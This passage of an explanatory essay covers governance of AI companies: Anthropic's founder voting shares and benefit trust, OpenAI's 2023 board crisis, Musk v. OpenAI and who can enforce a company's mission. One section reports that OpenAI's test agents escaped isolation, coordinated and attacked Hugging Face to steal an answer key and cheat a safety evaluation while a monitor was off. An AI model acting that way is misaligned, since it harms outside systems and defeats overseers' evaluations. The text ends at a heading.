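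The founders hold the Class F share through a limited liability company, the Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic has long described as a co-founder, is not a member. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as saying it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder.

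Four of the seven members are enough to direct the whole 50.1%. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if the continuing founders cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the Class A vote. If Class A holders split 60 to 40 over a director, for example, the founders' votes would split the same way, and the public shareholders would in effect decide.

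The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so ordinary shares would have given him little voting power. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that by September the company was asking shareholders to approve the extra votes. The data company Palantir gave its three founders similar shares when it listed in 2020, but theirs are limited to just under half the votes.

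### The trustees

The founders cannot use their majority to fill the four seats that belong to the LTBT. The trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Neither shareholders nor public bodies elect trustees. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit.

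Anthropic's founders helped pick the first five trustees. One of those trustees, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, says the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees' short terms add to the risk, because a majority could presumably remove an awkward colleague within a year by declining to reappoint them.

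Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, meaning they have no financial stake in its success. They could still fit that description if they were paid a fixed fee for their work, but not if they were paid in shares.

The trustees' powers are narrower than some reports suggest. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. The trust seems able to stop them only indirectly. According to Popular AI, Anthropic's filing states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. When Anthropic introduced the trust, it wrote that it expected the trustees to focus on extreme events and long-term issues. They might, for example, make sure that the company's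 leaders had good reason to check new models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

The trust has also had less control over the board in practice than "four of seven" implies. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's lawyers, describes a plan for the trustees to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Anthropic later enlarged the board, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors.

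In April 2026 the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. A month later Jay Kreps, another director they had chosen, resigned. His seat was still empty in early October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed the board. The trust had chosen Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, so for several months the trust's three directors could not have outvoted the other three if each group had voted together.

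Zinner also notes that the trust needs additional approval to fill one of its four seats. If whoever gives that approval rejected every candidate, the trustees would have only three directors entirely of their own choosing, which is not a majority.

### Changing or overruling the trust

The founders cannot use their 50.1% to abolish the trust through an ordinary charter amendment. An amendment needs the board's approval, and a class of shares also votes separately on any amendment that would damage its special rights. The trust chooses most of the board and holds the only Class T share, so it could block the change at either stage. Overriding the trustees therefore requires a special clause that doesn't need their consent.

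Under Anthropic's 2023 design, most changes to the trust and its powers would need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change them without it. Anthropic called this a failsafe and justified it by saying the trust was experimental. The required supermajority would rise over time, as the company gained experience with the arrangement and the stakes grew.

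Critics thought the failsafe undid much of the promise, because enough investors could vote to end the trust and would be most likely to do so just after it had done something expensive. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported on a Harvard Law paper that made this objection a few months before the listing.

By October 2026 the charter contained no such clause. The only relevant provision loops found was for converting the Class T share into ordinary stock, which required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. loops concluded that if stockholders could still dissolve the trust, the mechanism must be in the trust agreement. Neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement that might have bound the trust's choice of directors was public.

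Mowshowitz reads the listing documents as giving the power to the founders and employees, who together can overrule the trust. The table compares his reading with the earlier rules. Its first two rows are based on Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which summarizes older company documents.

| Period | What it took to change the trust without its consent |
|---|---|
| 2023 to November 2024 | A stockholder supermajority, set at 75% on one of two alternative routes |
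| After November 2024 | 85% of stockholders generally, with a separate 75% threshold for the founders' voting stock |
| Charter of early October 2026 | No route in the charter |
| After the listing, according to Mowshowitz | The founders and employees together |

Class E shares are the best evidence for his reading. They pay nothing and carry no general vote, but Popular AI describes them as voting on "specified protections". Anthropic would have little reason to create such a class unless it wanted the staff's consent for something important. Stokel-Walker's report that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties also fits. Neither the founders nor outside investors could then remove the trust alone.

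However, "overrule" is probably too strong a word for what the founders and staff could do, because shareholders of a Delaware company do not make its business decisions. A vote against the trust could change who picks future directors, but it would not by itself reverse a decision by the current board to hold back a model.

The protection offered by the employees' vote depends on when they would use it. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they worry about dangerous AI, which makes them harder to buy out than a pension fund, but they also own a lot of stock. If Mowshowitz is right, the new arrangement leaves the trust exposed to a coalition of colleagues who work together every day and whose wealth depends on the same share price, rather than to investors as under the old failsafe.

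### A disputed release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would bring in $5 billion over the next three months. The company's tests suggest the model could help criminals break into hospital networks. The trust's directors want three more months of work. The founders believe the existing safeguards are good enough and that a less careful rival will release something similar within weeks.

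The first difficulty is that a decision to release a model may never reach Anthropic's board. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the company's prospectus explicitly requiring management to defer to the board on a release. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has written authority to halt one. Anthropic's directors could adopt a rule requiring their approval before releasing any model above some level of capability, but they would need a majority to pass it, and it would be wise to do so before a dispute over a particular release began.

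If the matter reaches the board and all four trust seats are full, the board approves the delay by four votes to three. If one of those seats is empty, the vote is three to three. Under the pre-listing rules, Dario Amodei would then break the tie in favor of release, unless he had a conflict of interest. The delay also fails if a single trust director changes sides. That could easily happen with $5 billion at stake, because Anthropic's directors have to weigh stockholders' financial interests even on questions of safety.

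If the delay passes, the founders can use their Class F share to replace three directors, but those three already agree with them. They can't remove the other four themselves, but they can appeal to the trustees, who may dismiss a director for being too cautious or too compliant. With four trustees in office, a two-to-two split would leave the board unchanged.

The founders could also ask the employees to help them change the trust by a vote. The vote would take time to organize, and the three months might well be over before it finished, so the threat of a vote would matter more for the next release.

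The founders' strongest leverage over the trust's directors comes from outside the charter. The directors can dismiss a chief executive who ignores them, but they cannot train models, serve customers or keep the staff from leaving. If the founders said they would resign and that most of the researchers would follow, the directors would have to decide whether a three-month delay was worth the risk of losing the company.

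### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board faced almost exactly this choice in 2023, with fewer legal obstacles than Anthropic's directors would have. The nonprofit controlled the business completely, and no investor could elect or remove a director.

The board had six members. On November 17, four of them dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed his ally Greg Brockman as chair. The four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no details. Brockman resigned the same day.

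Despite its large investment, Microsoft had no seat on the board and heard about the dismissal only shortly before the public did. By Monday morning Satya Nadella had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there would be jobs for everyone. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, signed too.

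In the letter, the employees also said the directors had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The employees thought this proved the directors unfit to oversee OpenAI. The reported position was still a coherent reading of the mission, since a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe has no duty to keep a particular company alive.

Late on November 21, less than five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

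The directors had all the legal power they needed but still lost, because they could not force the staff to stay. Microsoft's offer made the threat of a mass departure believable. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with models and debts but few people to run it. Money probably mattered too, since OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

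Altman's dismissal does not clearly show how a board's decision on safety grounds would fare. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal concluded that a breakdown in trust had caused it, not concerns about product safety. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Directors who could point to a specific dangerous model and explained themselves on the first day might have kept more of the staff's support. The old board also won some concessions, since Altman agreed to the review and did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

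At Anthropic, the people who would lead such a walkout also hold half of the general vote, and the staff have a vote of their own. A dispute there would be less likely to look like a revolt, because the founders and employees could use the company's own procedures. The trust's directors would have one advantage over OpenAI's old board, because the trustees could keep replacing any who resigned under pressure, unless the founders and staff managed to change the trust.

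### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders tried to get legal protection for their mission after they sold the London laboratory to Google in 2014. Its leaders negotiated for years for more independence. Among other ideas, the founders proposed a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had called off the talks that April.

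DeepMind had almost nothing to bargain with. Google's parent, Alphabet, owned all its shares and could choose every director. DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies. In 2019 it lost about £477 million, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. An independent DeepMind would have needed someone else to pay for its computing and researchers, and Alphabet had no obvious reason to give up a company it had paid for.

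In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is one of the people who sought independence. He has a great deal of influence inside Alphabet because its leaders value his work, and they could withdraw that influence.

DeepMind's staff might have had the power to walk out, as OpenAI's did, but they never used it to win independence. Timing is the more useful comparison. Anthropic created its trust while investors still wanted a stake in the company, so it could make the trust a condition of their investment, whereas DeepMind's founders asked for theirs after the buyer already owned the company.

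### Founder control

Anthropic gave its founders extra votes to help protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's sources. A listed company publishes results every quarter, and an investor who plans to sell next month loses money if a model comes out late. If the disputed release above were delayed, the shares might fall sharply. Shareholders with a majority of the general vote could then use the next election to replace three directors with people who would push for speed.

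Extra votes also help prevent takeovers. A bidder who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general vote, and the trust would still choose most of the board. Founders have long used special shares this way. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through stock with ten votes a share. At the *New York Times*, public shareholders elect under a third of the directors and a family trust chooses most of the rest. Defenders of this arrangement say it has protected the newspaper's journalism from investors who would have cut it.

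But this protection applies whether the founders delay a dangerous model or rush one out. Elon Musk had firm control of xAI when it dropped its public benefit status. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's filing downplays both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic's founders may need restraining as well as its investors.

Founders can also keep their votes after losing the judgment that justified them. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, compared American companies whose founders held shares with extra votes. Seven or more years after listing, companies whose founders kept those votes permanently were worth noticeably less than companies where the extra votes expired. The comparison suggests that control without a time limit tends to work less well as a company ages, though share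 prices are a poor measure of a public mission. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company "indefinitely", with the trust taking over once enough of them have left. He doubts that the trust would put safety specialists in charge, because he regards it as a body for good governance in general.

Nasdaq's rules give the founders slightly more freedom. Because the founders hold more than half of the general vote, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company", which Nasdaq does not require to have a majority of independent directors. The trust's four seats may make up for that if the trustees fill them with people willing to disagree with Dario Amodei.

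Much of the case for the Class F share is weaker at Anthropic than it would be elsewhere, because the trust already prevented outside shareholders from replacing a majority of the directors. The share mainly strengthened the founders' control over three seats and the general vote.

The founders' fixed 50.1% may also have helped protect the trust from investors. Under the older failsafe, investors who gathered a large enough supermajority could have removed the trustees, and a stock-market listing would have let a determined group buy votes openly. The founders' 50.1% makes removing the trustees much harder. But the trust was supposed to check the company's leaders as well as its investors, and the founders now hold half of what Mowshowitz thinks is needed to remove it.

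Anthropic could have kept most of the protection while giving the founders narrower voting rights. It could have let them vote their 50.1% only on takeovers and on changes to the mission or the trust, required the trustees' consent for any change that weakened the trustees, and left the three remaining board seats to Class A holders. The founders could still have turned away a hostile bidder, but they would have needed others' support to keep their own board seats.

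## Who can enforce the mission

If the founders, trustees and directors who control a mission-driven company all stop taking its mission seriously, someone else would have to sue to enforce it. They would need standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Members of the public usually don't have it, even when the company says it exists to benefit humanity.

The law leaves most enforcement of a charity's mission to public officials and gives a few private people narrower rights, because if anyone could sue, rivals and people with grudges could keep a charity in court for years. But the right to enforce a mission seldom belongs to the people with the strongest motive to use it, and those who hold it often lack the motive or the information.

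| Possible enforcer | Right to sue | Information | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Usually none | Whatever the company publishes | Often strong |
| State attorneys general | Broad, but mainly over charities | Can demand documents | Depends on the office's priorities |
| A nonprofit's directors | Over their own charity, in some states | Full access | Weak if they also oversee the company |
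| Donors | Doubtful unless the gift had conditions | Little | Sometimes strong |
| Stockholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) | Only with a large enough holding | Some company records | Weak when the mission costs them money |
| Tax authorities | Over tax status and payments to insiders | Tax filings and audits | Limited to tax law |
| Securities regulators and investors | Over false or misleading statements | Company filings | Strongest after investors lose money |

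### Donors and charitable trusts

A donor to a charity generally gives up control over the money. Under the conventional legal position, state authorities, not individual donors, enforce a charity's obligations, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

A donor has a better case if the gift came with a definite purpose. A court may then find that the gift created a charitable trust, which means the recipient must hold the money and use it only for that purpose. If the recipient breaks the trust, the court can undo a transaction, remove the people responsible from office or order them to restore the money. Restored money normally goes back to the charitable purpose, not to the donor who sued.

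Few donors would pay for years of litigation on those terms. Elon Musk could easily afford to, but he also owned a competitor of the company he was suing.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes the messages his lawyers used to argue that he had attached conditions to the money. When Sam Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, Musk replied that they needed to discuss governance because he did not want to fund something that took a wrong turn. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely.

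By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they needed a for-profit arm to raise money, but they disagreed over whether Musk would control it. He left the board in February 2018. OpenAI has used that history against him in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which reproduces remarks from 2017 in which Musk himself discussed turning the nonprofit into a "B-corp" or a "C-corp", both for-profit companies.

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024 and filed a new suit in federal court that August. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of moving the nonprofit's technology and staff into a for-profit business and then making deals with Microsoft worth $13 billion in total that left the nonprofit with little. Brockman's stake had grown to $30 billion.

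In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to reject four of the claims without a trial, but she refused. She did reject a claim that Microsoft had unfairly enriched itself at Musk's expense. However, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she found "considerable evidence" for letting a jury decide whether Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI breach its duties.

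Two claims against OpenAI and its leaders eventually reached the jury: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else.

Musk asked for far more than he had donated. He wanted $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also asked for Altman's removal from the board (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the donations, or about $3,500 for every dollar Musk gave.

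The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and lasted three weeks. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. He also pressed Brockman about a journal entry that described starting a for-profit and cutting Musk out as "morally bankrupt."

OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations were too general to create a trust and that the nonprofit had spent them years earlier. They added that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world. They argued that Musk sued because he had failed to get control of OpenAI and wanted to hold back a competitor.

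Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly kept AI safety out of the trial. She told the lawyers that a federal court might one day hear a case about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial", which concerned only an alleged breach of charitable trust.

### The verdict and the time limit

The outcome of Musk's case against OpenAI depended on when he learned of the alleged breach. He had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years to sue over unjust enrichment. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) gives August 2021 as the cut-off for the trust claim, three years before he filed the federal case.

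OpenAI argued that Musk had sued much too late, since his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk testified that he had come to understand what was happening in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. He said he recognized the breach only when Microsoft made its $10 billion deal with OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to end the case over timing because the two sides disagreed about the facts. But The Ringer (2026) notes that old tweets, emails and term sheets suggested Musk had held the same view of OpenAI years before the cut-off.

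On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both claims were filed too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and immediately dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the clerk interrupted a separate hearing on remedies, an hour into Wazzan's testimony, to say the jury had finished.

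The verdict form in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had eight questions, and the jurors stopped after answering those about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had broken it. Murray and Andhov (2026) stress in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the core claims were therefore never ruled on. It also remains unclear whether a donor to a nonprofit AI laboratory has standing to challenge its conversion into a business.

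Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called it a "substantive" decision because he thought it meant Musk had saved up his claims to use as a weapon against a competitor. The jury rejected Musk's account of what he knew and when, but it did not find that OpenAI had kept its promises, though it might have rejected his other arguments too. Goldman quotes an analysis from the trial's first week according to which most legal analysts thought Musk's case was weak.

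Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a charity changes gradually. If a donor sues as soon as the charity sets up a for-profit arm, the charity may respond that the nonprofit still controls everything and has lost nothing, but if the donor waits until investors have gained much more, it may respond that the change happened years ago. Without a time limit, though, a donor could wait to see whether the business became valuable before deciding to object.

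Gonzalez Rogers told the parties that she would follow her spoken dismissal with a brief written ruling. The written ruling matters because federal rules require a judge who uses an advisory jury to make her own findings of fact, and an appeals court reviews those findings. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court.

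Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The article by The Decoder (2026) reports only that he planned to appeal, although some headlines said he already had. A federal litigant normally has 30 days to file after the court enters judgment. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, since appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings, such as when someone learned something. If Musk won the appeal, the most likely result would be further proceedings on the questions the jury never reached.

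### The attorneys general and OpenAI

A state attorney general would not have had Musk's problem with standing, because the office represents the public's interest in charities. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such cases. An attorney general can ask a court to block a transaction, recover charitable assets or remove a charity's directors. The verdict against Musk does not bind attorneys general, because they took no part in his case.

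The attorneys general of Delaware and California have authority over OpenAI's nonprofit, which is incorporated in Delaware and based in California. Neither has the same authority over Anthropic, which has never been a nonprofit and so holds no charitable assets.

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Not For Private Gain and the EyesOnOpenAI coalition urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. The Delaware Department of Justice reviewed the plan for more than a year. California declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. The next month, OpenAI's board decided to keep the nonprofit in control. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) listed "engagement with your office" and with Delaware's among the reasons for that decision.

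The officials had good reasons to negotiate rather than sue. OpenAI needed their consent quickly because investors had made some of their money conditional on the conversion. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that Microsoft could also have blocked the plan, but agreed to it in return for its new stake and changes to the partnership. A lawsuit would have taken years, and even winning might only have preserved the old structure, under which the board had tried to dismiss Altman and failed within five days. By negotiating, the officials obtained terms that a court would probably not have ordered, such as the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions.

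Not For Private Gain called the result a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal but still "inherently contrary" to its charitable mission. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on what OpenAI owed the public. The attorneys general accepted the exchange, so they would find it awkward to argue later that it was unlawful.

The two attorneys general can still act if OpenAI breaks the conditions. The California Attorney General signed the memorandum "on behalf of the People of the State of California" and could presumably ask a court to enforce it. Both offices also keep their ordinary powers over charities.

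Some conditions would be much easier to enforce than others. If OpenAI failed to publish its annual report, a judge could order it to do so. An attorney general would need minutes, emails or testimony to show that directors had considered stockholders' money in a safety decision. The attorney general's office can demand such evidence only if it already suspects a breach. The office also has many other duties, and an elected attorney general may not want a long fight with a large local employer.

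California's AI safety law, SB 53, gives the state a narrower power. A large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI published a framework to satisfy the law in May 2026, but Not For Private Gain (2026) found it weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework, which commits OpenAI to stop developing a model once it reaches certain critical capabilities. The state can therefore penalize OpenAI for violating the weaker framework. One watchdog says OpenAI broke the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI disputes this.

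### The first year under the agreements

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. It confirmed OpenAI's full compliance with five and rated it "presumed compliant" on eight, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. It found no definite breaches, but judged OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three commitments and partly compliant on one. It rated one uncertain and said it was too early to judge the other two.

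The table gives its main concerns, with OpenAI's answers and later events where there are any.

| Alleged or possible failure | Evidence in September 2026 | Answer or later event |
|---|---|---|
| Directors may not be putting safety first | OpenAI's models attacked another company during testing | OpenAI announced new safeguards and slowed some training |
| The nonprofit lacks staff to oversee the company | It had no known oversight staff and no chief executive | Board chair Bret Taylor testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" |
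| The Foundation had not named a second director of its own | Only Zico Kolter sat solely on its board | Paul Christiano joined on September 9 |
| Most directors may not be independent | Six of ten had business ties to OpenAI or its market | OpenAI Group's board decides who is independent, and only Altman is a manager |
| Three required board committees may not exist | OpenAI had not named their members | No answer reported |
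| OpenAI had not published a report on its mission | No report had appeared | The first was due around late October |
| Protections for teenagers may be inadequate | Florida's attorney general had sued | OpenAI introduced parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers |

The most serious concern involves Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. According to a multistate letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026), the attack's purpose was to steal an answer key and cheat on a safety evaluation.

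Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and prevented the attack by its models. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed a server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. One of its main monitoring systems was not running on those tests. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had already made it public.

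These facts are good evidence of poor safety practice but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the mission-only rule, which governs what directors may take into account. Staff may have made the decisions without telling any director, or the directors may have been badly mistaken about the risk. To judge whether the directors broke the rule, an outsider would need to know what the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee had heard about earlier failures, which OpenAI has not disclosed. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

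Kolter, the committee's chair, testified at the Musk trial that it had formally requested two delays to model releases and had caused others by asking for more information. He said he had met no resistance. The dates of these delays and the reasons for them are not public.

The group also criticizes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to review it at least yearly but had not updated it since April 2025. The framework set no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, although OpenAI had already rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI said it would update the framework and had paused some of Astra's training. Not For Private Gain credits the company for this but objects that it acted only after a serious incident.

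A smaller complaint is about how the nonprofit spends its money. In June 2026, the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a program to help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to pay their contributions from company funds. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid for its own membership, the Foundation has spent charitable money on one of the company's expenses. An attorney general would find that case much more familiar than a dispute over AI safety.

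### The October report card

A year after the restructuring, the *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Its main example was the appointment of Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board only, about seven weeks before the deadline, while OpenAI was under heavy criticism for the Hugging Face incident. The report card suggested that the appointment was a public relations move.

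The motive may matter less than what Christiano does on the board. The more important criticism is that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. The agreements allow this, so an attorney general could hardly treat it as a breach. The report card accepts that Christiano's appointment met California's requirement for a "current" director, though someone might argue that the word excludes a newcomer.

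The report card also alleges a pattern of self-dealing, in which directors or executives profit personally from the company's contracts. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.

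A court can judge self-dealing more easily than whether a company benefits humanity, because it can ask whether directors with no personal interest in a contract approved it and whether the price was fair. The shareholdings give officials a specific reason to request the contracts and board minutes, though they do not show that OpenAI overpaid anyone.

According to the report card, OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission when it restructured and has closed four safety teams over roughly two years. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI compliant on the mission because it found no public change since the restructuring. The two assessments are compatible because they cover different periods.

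California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident, and a U.S. House committee has opened an inquiry into OpenAI. On October 14 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has disclosed several other incidents and has asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. The report card criticizes OpenAI's own reforms because they remain voluntary.

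### Directors who object

A nonprofit's directors have better information than any other possible enforcer. Delaware lets directors inspect records related to their job, so Christiano and Kolter can read nonpublic Foundation documents. If a majority of the Foundation's directors thought OpenAI Group had abandoned the mission, they could replace the company's board without going to court.

A director in the minority has fewer options. California law lets a single director of a charity formed in the state sue over a breach of charitable trust, and a court can stop the breach or award damages to the charity. OpenAI's nonprofit was formed in Delaware, so a lone director's right to sue there is less certain.

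A director who sued would also be accusing colleagues of disloyalty, and might lose their cooperation and eventually the board seat. Directors who serve on both boards have even less reason to sue, since they might be among the defendants.

### Stockholders with a mission

Stockholders who own enough of a public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance competing interests. A court could then stop a planned transaction or order the directors to reconsider a decision, but it is less likely to award damages.

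Most stockholders have little financial reason to bring such a case, but a charity that owns stock might want to enforce the mission even if that lowered the value of its shares. Anthropic's employees plan to give billions of dollars of shares to charities, and a charity that kept $2 million worth could meet the threshold for a listed company. It would still need a lot of money for lawyers, as well as evidence, which it could seek by asking to inspect company records.

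At OpenAI Group, the Foundation easily owns enough stock to sue, but the directors it shares with the company would have to approve the lawsuit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably could not sue as a stockholder, because its single share is not a large holding and cannot be traded.

### Tax authorities

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can act if insiders take money from a charity. For example, if the OpenAI Foundation sold a director shares worth $100 million for $60 million, the director would owe $10 million, a 25% tax on the improper benefit of $40 million. The director would also have to return the benefit or face a further tax of $80 million, which is 200% of it.

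These penalties strongly deter people from taking a charity's money, but they have little bearing on how a company develops AI. The IRS's strongest remedy is to revoke a charity's tax exemption, which would take money from the cause that enforcement was meant to protect. Tax law also keeps IRS investigations confidential, so critics may never learn whether their complaints led to anything.

The IRS has even less influence over a public benefit corporation, which pays tax like any other business. The same is true of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund while it remains a subsidiary of the company rather than a charity.

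### Regulators and misled investors

Securities law requires companies to tell investors the truth about anything important to their decision to invest. The Securities and Exchange Commission can investigate false statements, seek fines and ask a court to bar executives from running public companies. According to the report card, ten state attorneys general have asked the commission to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

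Investors can also sue for themselves. If a prospectus contains an important false statement, people who bought shares in the offering do not have to prove that the company lied deliberately. Suppose Anthropic's prospectus had said that directors reviewed the risks of every new model, and investors later learned that this was false. If the shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $63, each buyer could claim up to $20 a share. Claims on all 1.127 billion shares Anthropic sold in its listing could total about $22.5 billion, though the company could reduce that sum by showing that the price had fallen for other reasons.

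No other enforcer in the table can so plausibly threaten a company with a loss of that size, and lawyers paid a share of the winnings have a strong incentive to look for such cases. But the money would go to investors, and the company's remaining shareholders, including charities, would bear the cost. Investors could also sue for the opposite reason, if a company had promised profits and then quietly sacrificed them for its mission.

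A company can also protect itself by promising less. Courts often treat a general statement such as "we are committed to safety" as too vague to mislead anyone, and a clear warning makes it harder for investors to argue that they were deceived. Anthropic's warning that its founders can revoke their pledges makes an investor lawsuit over a broken pledge very unlikely to succeed.

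## Whether the legal form changes what AI companies do

No court has yet ruled on whether an AI company kept to its mission, so the mission depends on what the people in charge decide. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, has studied whether a company's legal form affects those decisions. The AI Now Institute, a public-interest AI research group, published her work on November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

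### The AI Now study

Lévesque compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic because their legal forms differ and some have changed over time. Google's parent is an ordinary corporation. OpenAI has been a nonprofit, a capped-profit company and a public benefit corporation (PBC), while Anthropic combines a PBC with a trust. If legal form shaped how companies act, the three should act differently when their missions conflict with making money. She describes each structure, compares it with what the company has done, and then looks for ways to hold the companies to their missions.

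Lévesque finds that all three companies start from the idea that AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, but end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". Her *Coming Soon* (2026), which announced the study, says more cautiously that corporate structure "alone" does not make the companies live up to their missions. She expects stock-market listings to weaken their incentive to try.

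One clear exception would refute the first version, because it uses the word "any". In several decisions in 2026, pursuing the mission had a financial cost.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

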